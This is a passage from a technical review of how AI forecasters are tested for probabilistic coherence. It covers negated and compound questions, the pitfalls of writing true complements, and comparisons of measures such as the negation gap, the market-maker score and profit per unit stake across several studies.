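A compound question has to make sense by itself, because the forecaster answers it without seeing the questions it came from. GPT-4o therefore has to merge two sets of resolution criteria without losing any details. Printing both original questions and adding "did both happen?" would have been safer, but Paleka and colleagues decided against it, partly because models might treat such an unnatural format differently. They concede that matching the criteria to the compound event is difficult and that only the newest models of the time could do it.

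Combining questions at random would produce absurd ones, such as how likely SpaceX is to be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. To avoid this, a model rates up to 2,000 combinations on a scale of 0 to 10 for how much sense it makes to consider the two questions together, and the pipeline keeps the 200 best for each kind of check. In the scoring instructions' example, Donald Trump winning the 2024 election pairs reasonably well with strong economic growth in 2025, but not with a new deadlift record. Using related events also makes the checks harder, because a forecaster has to judge how much one event affects the other. With unrelated events, it could just multiply their probabilities to get the chance that both happen.

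Another model call then verifies the logic. The instructions for the consequence check include examples. "At least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the number of residents also depends on the world's population. An epidemic defined as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people does imply one defined as more than 10. If the second question only says "a large number of people", the model has to reject the pair, because being vaguer does not make a criterion weaker.

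Finally, the forecaster gets each question in a separate query. Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters, built on models now about two years old, with and without written reasoning. Most answered 5,000 sets of questions, 500 for each kind of check. None could search for news.

### Where the construction fails

The Mars question's criteria allow a year more than its title does, so a negation written from the title can go wrong. Suppose a model writes a negation that resolves Yes if nobody has landed by the start of 2030. A landing in June 2030 would then make both the original question and its negation resolve Yes. If a forecaster assigns a 3% chance to a first landing during 2030, its two probabilities should sum to 1.03, and the tester would wrongly record an error.

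Clauses about doubtful cases can have the opposite effect. One of the pipeline's own questions, about a Russian crewed mission to the Moon, resolves No if public information is ambiguous. A negation that copies this clause also resolves No in an ambiguous case, so the correct probabilities for the two questions sum to less than 1. To be a true complement, the negation would have to resolve Yes in an ambiguous case, which looks strange enough that a model might treat it as an error.

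Some base questions are faulty before anyone negates them. A question about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest first defines success as yields at or above the five-year average, then as production at least 5% above it. A harvest 2% above average meets only the first definition. This question passed the quality checks, and GPT-4o copied the contradiction into a version about Pakistan. A forecaster could use one definition for the question and the other for its negation, and it would be hard to blame the forecaster for the resulting inconsistency.

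Paleka and colleagues give an error rate for the recorded outcomes but not for the step that verifies the logic. If one pair in twenty were faulty, the faulty pairs would not explain why OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks, but they could explain a good share of the failures of a model that failed only one in ten.

The instructions for forecasters that reason before answering also contain a mistake. They say the probability should be small if it is "unlikely the question resolves NO", which is the reverse of what the researchers meant. Most models probably understood anyway, because the same instructions ask for the probability of a Yes.

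Negations written by hand can also fail to be exact opposites of the original questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, took questions from ForecastBench and wrote the negations themselves. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still be chief executive on 1 January 2027. If he resigns, the answer to both is No. Another pair asks whether Bitcoin will trade above $120,000 before 1 August 2026 and whether it will stay at or below that price through 1 August. If it first crosses that price on 1 August, the answer to both is No. The Bitcoin gap hardly matters, but the Tesla gap matters more because chief executives often leave by resigning.

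### Events whose logic is certain

Andrews and Sarkar avoid these problems by defining events with numbers, so nobody can dispute the wording. They give a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, scaled so that their standard deviation is 1. The next day's return must fall into one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. An event is any choice of bins, such as "below −1 or above 1". There are 2⁴ = 16 possible choices. Dropping the impossible event (no bins) and the certain one (all four) leaves 14: four single bins, six pairs and four triples. The complement of an event is the remaining bins. The probability of a return between −1 and 1 must equal the sum of the probabilities of the two middle bins.

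The sample has 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 dates between 15 August and 23 December 2025. Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for most of their experiments. All the dates fall after its release, so its training data cannot contain the returns. In the baseline test, they put each of the 14 questions for each stock-day to the model in a new session and asked for a probability to four decimal places. They ran five passes of these 1,400 questions on GPT-OSS-120B and one pass on each of 14 other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

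The design extends easily from one day to four, which gives 256 possible sequences of bins and keeps the relations between events exact. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, assuming the stock was still trading. They measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents for the distant days, compared with 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts.

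Andrews and Sarkar's test is more rigorous than the pipeline of Paleka and colleagues. No faulty question pair can produce a false alarm, and the measure detects any incoherence among the 14 answers, including kinds that nobody wrote a check for. Andrews and Sarkar can also change one feature of the prompt while keeping the events the same.

This design makes the questions less realistic. Prediction markets do sell contracts on stock returns, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, but few people ask a chatbot whether a scaled return will land in the second or fourth bin. The prompt lists 60 past returns, so the model can answer sensibly by counting how many fell in each bin. It doesn't have to interpret long criteria or draw on political knowledge, so trouble with either can't explain a failure. Andrews and Sarkar accept that their results are not direct evidence about other subjects, and a model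 that passes this test might still contradict itself about an election.

The experiment by Li and colleagues on Jev and Qwen3.8-27B lies in between. Its questions are about real passages of text, but each one begins by defining three labels and stating that exactly one applies, so the logic is part of the question. Each forecasting question could likewise list every possible outcome. But the list would supply alternatives the model might otherwise miss, and a tester may want to find out which ones it misses.

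### Asking separately or together

Filbry and colleagues directly compared the two ways of asking. They used 30 scenarios: ten pairs of an event and its negation, ten pairs of wordings for one event, and ten series of six nested events, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75% and so on up to 95% of Donbass. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Each model first answered every question in a separate conversation. It then answered the related questions one after another in a single conversation, with its earlier answers still visible.

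These are some of Gemini's answers from separate conversations:

| Question | Probability | Related question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before 1 September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

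When the related questions were asked in separate conversations, the models' answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in a single conversation, Gemini's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma's in one of the 30, and Qwen's also broke them less often.

The high violation rates call for some caution because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. A pair of answers that sums to 1.01 is a violation, and so is Gemini's pair on Taiwan, which sums to 1.23. A series of six answers fails if any of its 15 pairs is in the wrong order. They also let answers vary at random and did not measure how many violations this variation alone would cause. Comparing the two settings gives much better evidence than either rate alone, since both used the same questions and the same strict rule.

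Andrews and Sarkar found a similar contrast in GPT-OSS-120B. Incoherence fell when they asked about an event and its complement in one query. It dropped almost to zero when they asked about all 14 events at once, in random order, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce.

Asking questions together does not always reduce incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar paired events that were neither complements nor nested, such as two overlapping choices of bins, incoherence rose above the level for single questions. It also rose when they showed the model the returns of two stocks and asked about only one. Extra material in the prompt seems to interfere with the model's answers unless it helps with the question.

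When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, shuffled and without labels showing how they were related, the average negation gap was 0.064, the same as for separate requests. The answers changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated the same request. Jev's inner workings are not public, but it may answer each question without using the others. By contrast, a language model that writes 14 numbers in a row can use the earlier numbers when it writes the next.

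Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of estimates that carries over from one conversation to the next. Their results fit that conclusion, but a model that has just given a 35% chance of a blockade of Taiwan can get 65% for no blockade by subtraction alone. If the negated question had come first, Gemini might have answered 88% for no blockade and then 12% for a blockade. Each conversation would be coherent, but one user would come away with a 35% chance of a blockade and the other with 12%. Asking the questions in both orders, in separate conversations, would reveal such a difference.

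A test within one conversation mainly measures whether a model can apply the rules to numbers already in its context. GPT-5's nearly perfect sums in the study of the 2020 election came from such a test. Separate queries measure whether the model produces compatible estimates from different starting points, which is much harder.

Which test is more useful depends on how people will use the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar chose separate sessions because questions usually come from different users who share no context. A bank whose staff each ask their own question about interest rates needs forecasts that are coherent across sessions. Filbry and colleagues were interested in AI systems for science, which would receive all the hypotheses and evidence in one conversation, so the easier test was the relevant one for them. They also recommended that such systems keep a written record of their current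 probabilities to stay coherent between conversations.

### Repeats and the noise floor

A model whose answers vary at random will show a negation gap even when its average answers are coherent. Suppose its answers to a question and its negation average 0.6 and 0.4, and each varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the average gap is nearly 0.06. The *noise floor* is the incoherence that random variation alone would produce.

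To estimate it, Li and colleagues put every question to Jev twice. Write s₁ and s₂ for the probabilities of a statement on the first and second pass, and n₁ and n₂ for those of its negation. The noise floor is the average, over all pairs of questions, of

|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

Suppose the answers are 0.70 and 0.38 on the first pass, and 0.68 and 0.37 on the second. The sums are 1.08 and 1.05. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels any steady bias, so the remaining difference of 0.03 comes from noise. This difference contains the noise of both passes, so on average it is √2 times as large as the noise in one. Dividing by √2 gives 0.021. A single pair gives an unreliable estimate, but the average over hundreds of pairs is a fair one. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed, and approximate for Jev, which rounds its answers to two decimals.

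Jev's negation gap was 0.064, about five times its noise floor of 0.013. Qwen3.8-27B's gap was 0.293 and its noise floor was 0.006, though its repeats covered only 20 of the 160 texts. Random variation therefore explains little of either system's incoherence.

Paleka and colleagues instead allow for noise by passing any forecaster whose incoherence is below a fixed threshold. They point out that nobody would discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another. Their method saves computation by avoiding repeated runs, but it gives the same allowance to a steady model and an erratic one. They leave estimating each forecaster's variance to future work.

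Noise doesn't appear to be the main problem, because averaging several answers doesn't fix the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers to each question from GPT-OSS-120B before measuring incoherence. Mathematically, this can't make their measure worse on average, but the improvement was only modest. The model had given identical answers on all five passes 95% of the time, so there was little variation to remove. Averaging Jev's two answers likewise reduced its gap only from 0.064 to 0.063.

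Repeating an identical question measures only the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes. A model could give the same number every time for each wording and still change its answer unpredictably between wordings. To find out whether the word "not" causes a gap, a tester should therefore also measure how far the answer moves under a rewording that keeps the meaning. Li and colleagues did not include such a comparison, but they mention an earlier audit of Jev in which negation caused no larger inconsistencies than a paraphrase did.

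### Taking a probability from a model

The result also depends on the readout. All the forecasting experiments in this section used a *written readout*, in which the model states a number. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, and Filbry and colleagues asked for a decimal number between 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues let some of their forecasters reason freely and had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, pick out the final probability, because they worried that a strict answer format would make the reasoning worse.

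A *first-token readout* calculates the forecast from the model's token probabilities instead of using a number the model states. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and before choosing each one they assign a probability to every token that could come next. The tester asks a yes/no question, tells the model to answer in one word, and looks up how likely the answer was to begin with "yes" or "no". Suppose the various spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.36, those of "no" 0.60, and all other tokens 0.04. The readout is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.60), or 0.375.

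That number describes what the model is about to write, and it may differ from the probability the model would state for the event. The method also works better for models that answer immediately than for models that reason first. In another experiment, a guessing game, Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and written numbers for those with it.

Li and colleagues tried both readouts on Qwen3.8-27B with the same 480 pairs of questions.

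| | First-token readout | Written readout |
|---|---|---|
| Average negation gap | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the two probabilities | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs that miss a sum of 1 by more than 0.1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs where both answers are below 0.5 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs where both answers are above 0.5 | 4 | 47 |

The model tended to reject both a statement and its negation under one readout, and to accept both under the other. Anyone who used only one readout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the direction of the model's bias, if it makes sense to say it has one.

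The written answers were also very coarse. All 960 took just eight different values, and 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. Answers of 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation sum to exactly 1, which helps explain why so few written pairs had sums more than 0.1 away from 1. When a pair's sum did miss 1, it tended to miss by a lot, because the model used few values in between.

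## How the size of an incoherence is measured

Gemini's two answers about a blockade of Taiwan summed to 1.23, and the two answers about the bill in the opening example summed to 1.1. The first pair is a little over twice as bad by the negation gap, which is the absolute difference between 1 and the sum, and nearly eight times as bad by the market-maker score. The tester's choice of measure affects which models look incoherent and on which kinds of question.

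### The negation gap

Fluri and colleagues used the negation gap to score the negation checks in their 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and called a gap above 0.2 a strong violation. A gap of 0.1 means that the model has in effect given the same event two probabilities ten percentage points apart.

A ten-point gap can matter much more at some probabilities than at others. Paleka and colleagues compare the pair 0.5 and 0.6 with the pair 0.89 and 0.01, where the first number is the forecast that an event happens and the second is the forecast that it doesn't. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1. In the first pair, the chance that the event doesn't happen is either 50% or 60%. In the second it is either 11% or 1%, and someone selling insurance against that outcome would charge eleven times as much at 11% as at 1%.

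The gap also applies only to an event and its complement, so Fluri and colleagues used a separate formula for each of their other checks. For rewordings, they took the largest difference between any two versions of a question. For conditional questions, they used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and took the square root of the difference between the two products. Each formula gives a number from 0 to 1, and they applied the cut-off of 0.2 to all of them.

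The 0.2 cut-off for a strong violation is much stricter for Bayes' rule checks than for negation checks. The Bayes' rule measure takes the square root of the difference between two products, so a difference just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For a negation check to count as one, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 58.8% of the Bayes' rule checks and 10.9% of the negation checks. The square root must account for some of that difference, but the two percentages alone don't show how much.

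### The market-maker score

A Dutch book has no natural size, because a bettor who doubles every stake doubles the profit. Filbry and colleagues gave this reason for recording only whether one exists. Paleka and colleagues wanted to measure the size, so they made the prices change with the bets.

The *market-maker score* treats the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a *market maker*, a dealer who always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by trading with this dealer. The dealer is a logarithmic market maker, which the economist Robin Hanson described in 2002. A trader who moves the price of a question from p to q earns ln q − ln p dollars if the question resolves Yes, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it resolves No, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 18 cents on a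 Yes and loses 22 cents on a No. Each further step costs more, so the trader can't repeat a winning trade forever.

For negation, the score has an exact formula. Suppose the model gives a to an event and b to its complement. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they sum to 1. If the event happens, the first question resolves Yes and the second No, and the trader's total profit is

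ln p − ln a + ln p − ln(1 − b) = ln( p² / (a(1 − b)) )

If the event doesn't happen, the profit is

ln( (1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b) )

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. That happens when

p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b)

and substituting this p into either profit gives the score:

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

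For 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They sum to 0.995, and the score is 0.010. The trader moves the price of "will pass" from 0.5 down to 0.449 and the price of "will not pass" from 0.6 down to 0.551:

| Trader's gain or loss, in cents | The bill passes | The bill does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| On "will pass" | −10.65 | +9.62 |
| On "will not pass" | +11.66 | −8.61 |
| Total | +1.0 | +1.0 |

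For the pair 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033, which sum to 0.972, and the score is 0.057. The second pair scores more than five times as high as the first, although their negation gaps are equal.

An approximation shows where the difference comes from. When the gap is small and the event's probability is near p, the score is about

gap² / (4p(1 − p))

Because the gap is squared, small errors raise the score very little. The gap between 0.5 and 0.51 is a tenth of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, but its score is only a hundredth as large. The denominator is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same gap produces a higher score when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

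Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at 0.01 to match the pair 0.5 and 0.6, so near the middle of the scale, a model's probabilities for an event and its complement can sum to almost 0.1 above or below 1 and still pass. Near the ends, a much smaller error can fail. A model that gives an event 0.01 and its complement 0.96 fails, although the sum is only 0.03 short of 1. A model that gives the complement 0.99 passes if it gives the event 0.01 but fails if it rounds that down to 0.

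This sensitivity comes from the logarithm. Paleka and colleagues' general definition also allows a market maker that pays by other scoring rules, including the Brier score. Under the Brier score, the guaranteed profit for a negation check is half the square of the gap, which is 0.005 for both pairs, so someone who uses that score has no reason to think 0.89 and 0.01 is the worse pair. The logarithmic version suits an insurer, for whom 1% and 11% are very different risks, better than a user who would act the same way on either number.

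### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues also compare a model with an imaginary forecaster who is coherent but imprecise. This forecaster answers each question by running a perfect simulator of the world 400 times and reporting the share of runs in which the event happened. Because each question gets a new set of runs, the forecaster's answers for an event and its complement rarely sum to exactly 1.

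The *frequentist metric* is based on how many standard deviations the model's answers lie from what this forecaster would give. If the answers are a and b, the sum of the forecaster's two answers has a standard deviation of about

√( (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / 400 )

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.035, so a sum that misses 1 by 0.1 is off by 2.9 standard deviations. For 0.89 and 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.016, and the same miss is about six standard deviations. Simulations rarely give an estimate far from the true probability when an event almost always or almost never happens, so this metric, too, is stricter near 0 and 1.

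To get a number that doesn't depend on the 400, Paleka and colleagues leave it out of the formula:

|a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers 0 or 1 to both questions. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster with 400 runs. Such a forecaster would fail about 1% of the time. The pair 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and just passes. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 runs to put the cut-off close to that of the market-maker score, and the number doesn't describe any real model.

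The two measures are nearly interchangeable on negation checks, since for small gaps the market-maker score is about half the square of the frequentist metric. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of its negation checks by the market-maker score and 61% by the frequentist metric. The measures agree less well on other checks. For the "but" check, where P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B but not A), o1-mini's failure rate was 60% by the market-maker score and 79% by the frequentist metric. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

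### Profit per unit stake

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the bets. Their bettor can hold at most one $1 ticket in total, bought or sold, and can split it into fractions across events. *Profit per unit stake* is the largest profit this bettor can guarantee.

A computer can find it exactly by solving a linear program, which means maximising a quantity subject to constraints that contain no squares or products of the unknowns. Number the events i = 1, 2, … and the possible outcomes j = 1, 2, …, and let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens under outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes xᵢ, with negative numbers for tickets sold, to make t as large as possible subject to

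Σᵢ xᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j

Σᵢ |xᵢ| ≤ 1

The first line requires a profit of at least t whatever happens, and the second caps the total stake.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with a particularly incoherent set of GPT-OSS-120B's answers. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These sum to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. Whatever the return, the tickets bought pay out exactly as much as the ticket sold, so the bettor keeps the difference in price, a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011.

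The same number can also be defined without a bettor, as the smallest amount e such that moving each answer by at most e can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising the answers for the two narrow ranges by 0.011 each and lowering the answer for the wide one by 0.011 makes them agree, and no smaller limit would be enough.

One half of this equivalence is that a bettor's guaranteed gain can't exceed the size of the correction. Suppose that changing each answer by at most a cent would make the set coherent. Then some probability distribution makes every combination of bets break even on average at the corrected prices. The stated prices differ from these by at most a cent per ticket, so a bettor limited to one ticket gains at most a cent on average, and a guaranteed gain can't exceed the average gain. The other half, that some combination of bets always reaches this limit, follows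 from the minimax theorem of game theory. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a proof in a few lines and traces the result to Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and De Bona and Finger in 2015.

For an event and its complement, profit per unit stake is half the negation gap. If the answers are 0.5 and 0.6, the gap is 0.1. A bettor who sells half of a $1 ticket on each side takes in 55 cents and pays out 50, for a profit of 5 cents. Lowering each answer by 0.05, to 0.45 and 0.55, would remove the gap.

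Under the second meaning, GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.002 shows that its 14 answers about a stock were typically within 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average of the 15 models, 0.199, so some of its answers typically had to move by about 20 percentage points to become coherent. Rounding to four decimal places moves an answer by at most 0.00005, so it can't add more than that to the score.

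### The same pairs under each measure

| Probabilities for an event and its complement | Negation gap | Market-maker score | Frequentist metric | Profit per unit stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| 0 and 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.331 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 and 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
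| 0.35 and 0.88 (Gemini on Taiwan) | 0.23 | 0.079 | 0.398 | 0.115 |

All the pairs except the first fail both tests that Paleka and colleagues use. Fluri and colleagues would count only the last as a strong violation.

The negation gap and profit per unit stake always rank pairs in the same order, because one is half the other. A model can improve on these measures only by bringing the sum of its two answers closer to 1. The market-maker score and the frequentist metric also depend on how close the answers are to 0 or 1, and they penalize the same gap more heavily near those extremes. For example, answers of 0 and 0.90 have the same gap as answers of 0.50 and 0.60, but their market-maker score is ten times as high, which means they are rated as more incoherent. If a model gives 0 to both sides, the score is infinite. A few incoherent pairs with answers near 0 or 1 can therefore dominate a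 model's average. A model that gives middling probabilities to everything will look more coherent by these two measures than by the gap, even if its forecasts are no better informed.

None of these measures shows how badly calibrated a model is. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of a forecaster who always correctly answers 1 or 0 when asked whether an event will happen, but always answers 0.5 when asked about its complement. If the event happens half the time, both kinds of answer are perfectly calibrated, yet every pair has a negation gap of 0.5. In a second example, the answers lie 3/16 from coherence on average, but without seeing outcomes, no one can prove a calibration error of more than 1/16. An auditor who reported 3/16 as the calibration error would be claiming three times as much as can be proved.

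### Adding scores together

A model usually answers many sets of questions, and the measures differ in how they combine the results across sets. For example, two models might each forecast ten unrelated events and their complements. The first gives 0.5 and 0.6 to one pair and coherent answers to the other nine, while the second gives 0.5 and 0.6 to all ten.

| Measure over all 20 answers | One bad pair | Ten bad pairs |
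|---|---|---|
| Average negation gap | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Market-maker score | 0.010 | 0.102 |
| Profit per unit stake | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Profit with a separate cap for each event | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The market-maker score adds up profits across questions, because each question has its own market and a trader can profit in all of them. Paleka and colleagues designed it partly so that scores from all ten kinds of check would be in the same unit. Profit per unit stake is the same for both models, because the bettor can hold only one ticket in total and gains nothing from having more places to bet. The last row uses a measure that Kato discusses, which caps the stake on each event separately and weights the events equally. This gives the average correction per answer, whereas Andrews and Sarkar measure the largest correction. They partly make up for using only the largest by averaging over 100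 stock-days.

Adding up market-maker scores can still count one mistake twice. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event, 0.6 to its complement and 0.4 to a paraphrase of the event. The negation check and the paraphrase check each give a score of 0.010, for a total of 0.020. Both scores come from the first answer, since the other two agree with each other. A trader who could bet on all three questions at once could guarantee a profit of only 0.0135.

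Sets with more questions also tend to score higher. If the existing answers stay the same, adding a question never lowers the market-maker score or profit per unit stake, because the bettor can ignore the new question. For the three candidates who each got a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing, each candidate's pair of answers scores 0, but a bettor who can combine tickets on all three makes a profit per unit stake of 0.067. Dragonevskiy defines a series of scores for bettors who may combine two tickets, three tickets and so on, and each score is never lower than the one before. The last score in the series may be impractical to compute, because checking a large collection of interlinked questions for full coherence is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

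The number of questions in a check can change which check looks hardest. In tests on questions about events up to 2028, GPT-4o had a higher average market-maker score on the chained conditional check, which has four questions, than on the negation check, which has two (0.044 against 0.033). Paleka and colleagues also report scaled scores, which match the original scores divided by the number of questions. On the scaled scores, GPT-4o does worse on negation (0.016 against 0.011).

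Andrews and Sarkar tried to separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of the logical links between them. They first asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks. Combining the separate sets of questions about each stock gave an incoherence score no higher than the worse set's own score, as the mathematics requires. Adding 16 questions about both stocks at once raised the average score by 0.0024. In a second experiment, they kept every set at eight questions and varied only whether the set contained all the parts that add up to another event in it. The sets that did scored 0.001 higher on average, so the extra incoherence doesn't come only from asking more questions.

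### Equalities and inequalities

Some of the rules in the consistency checks require probabilities to match exactly, and others only set limits. Under the negation rule, a model that gives an event a probability of 0.3 must give its complement 0.7 to be coherent. Under the consequence rule, where A implies B, a model that gives 0.3 to A can give B anything from 0.3 to 1.

This slack hides errors. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.2 to "A and B" and 0.75 to "A or B". It passes the "and" rule, which allows 0 to 0.3 for "A and B", and the "or" rule, which allows 0.5 to 0.8 for "A or B". But the "and with or" rule requires the last two answers to have the same sum as the first two, and they sum to 0.95 instead of 0.8. The frequentist metric for that check is 0.167, which is a clear failure.

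Under the 0.01 threshold, a forecaster that picks every answer at random between 0 and 1 passes about 58% of consequence checks, because half of its pairs are in the right order by chance and some of the rest are close enough to pass. It passes only about 16% of negation checks.

Real models show a similar pattern. These are failure rates by the market-maker score, for o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on questions from news articles and for GPT-4o on the questions about events up to 2028:

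| Check | Type of rule | o1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Inequality | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| And | Inequality | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Or | Inequality | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| Paraphrase | Equality | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Negation | Equality | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| And with or | Equality | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| But | Equality | 63% | 75% | 58% |

In every column, each inequality fails less often than each unconditional equality. The three conditional checks are also equalities, and they fit this pattern except that two models failed the expected evidence check slightly less often than the "or" check.

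The table does not show that GPT-4o understands implication seven times better than negation, because the implication check lets some errors pass. When a consequence pair is in the wrong order, Paleka and colleagues treat it as a failed paraphrase, so the scoring is the same as for negation. When the pair is in the right order, the model passes however large its error. If B is much more likely than A, even a large error in either answer will go unnoticed. The failure rate on an inequality therefore depends heavily on how close in probability the tester's events are. Comparing two models on the same check and the same questions avoids this problem, because both models then have the same room for error.

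## Negated questions

Negation is the simplest of the equality checks, but a failed check can have several causes. The two questions may not be exact opposites. The model may favour the answer "yes", mishandle the word "not", or change its answer whenever anyone rewords a question. A tester needs carefully written pairs and extra comparison questions to tell these causes apart.

### Writing a true complement

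A negated question needs the same deadline and criteria as the original, and every possible outcome must make exactly one of the two resolve Yes. The difficult outcomes are those between clear success and clear failure, and the question about a Russian crewed mission to the Moon, from the pipeline of Paleka and colleagues, has several. It resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2030, Russian astronauts land on the Moon and return safely to Earth, and Roscosmos or another space agency recognises the mission. It resolves No if public information is unclear.

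A faulty negation might read:

> Will Russia fail to launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030? This resolves Yes if no Russian crewed mission leaves for the Moon before 1 January 2030. If public information is unclear, it resolves No.

A correct one is longer:

> Will 2030 begin without Russia having completed a successful crewed mission to the Moon? A mission is successful if Russian astronauts land on the Moon and return safely to Earth, and Roscosmos or another space agency recognises it. The question resolves No if public information clearly shows that such a mission ended before 1 January 2030, and Yes otherwise.

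| What happens before 1 January 2030 | Original | Faulty negation | Correct negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew lands and returns safely | Yes | No | No |
| No crew leaves for the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |
| A crew flies around the Moon without landing | No | No | Yes |
| A crew lands in December but is still on its way home | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of a mission are unclear | No | No | Yes |

In the last three rows, the original and the faulty negation both resolve No, so the correct probabilities for the two sum to less than 1. The correct negation resolves No if the original's conditions for Yes are met and Yes otherwise, so its writer doesn't have to think of every odd case in advance.

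Questions about numbers need the same care. Fluri and colleagues paired "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" with a question about "less than or equal to half". If they had written "less than half", both questions would resolve No for a Senate with exactly 50 women. Their pair still has a small flaw, because both descriptions would be true at some point in 2035 if the number rose from 50 to 51 that year. Naming a single day would fix this.

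A question writer should also specify what "not" covers. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on scenarios in which the right conclusion depends on which formal meaning of negation applies. When the prompt left the meaning open, two frontier models defaulted to the same one, under which some questions have no definite answer. A yes/no forecasting question needs a definite answer, so its writer must specify whether the undecided cases count as yes or no.

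### Early results

Kassner and Schütze found in 2020 that language models of the time, such as BERT, hardly distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when filling in the next word. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that in a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions.

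Fluri and colleagues applied negation tests to forecasting, using 175 pairs of questions, none due to resolve before 2025. They let the models reason before answering and took the median of several runs. GPT-3.5 had an average negation gap of 0.34, about the same as the 0.33 expected from random answers between 0 and 1, and its gap exceeded 0.2 on 52.6% of pairs. GPT-4 did much better, with an average gap of 0.10.

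Fluri and colleagues also told the models to write out the opposite question and then answer both. This cut GPT-4's rate of gaps above 0.2 from 10.9% to 2.9%, and GPT-3.5's to 37.1%. GPT-4 could evidently apply the rule when it answered both questions together, but it often didn't take the opposite question into account unless told to.

Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on 200 negation pairs from forecasting websites and 300 from news articles. Its answers exceeded their threshold for inconsistency on 58% of the website pairs and 52% of the news pairs. These failure rates are not comparable with GPT-4's 10.9%, because Paleka and colleagues used a stricter threshold. The model's average market-maker score on the website pairs was 0.07, which is what a forecaster would get for giving a question a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.75.

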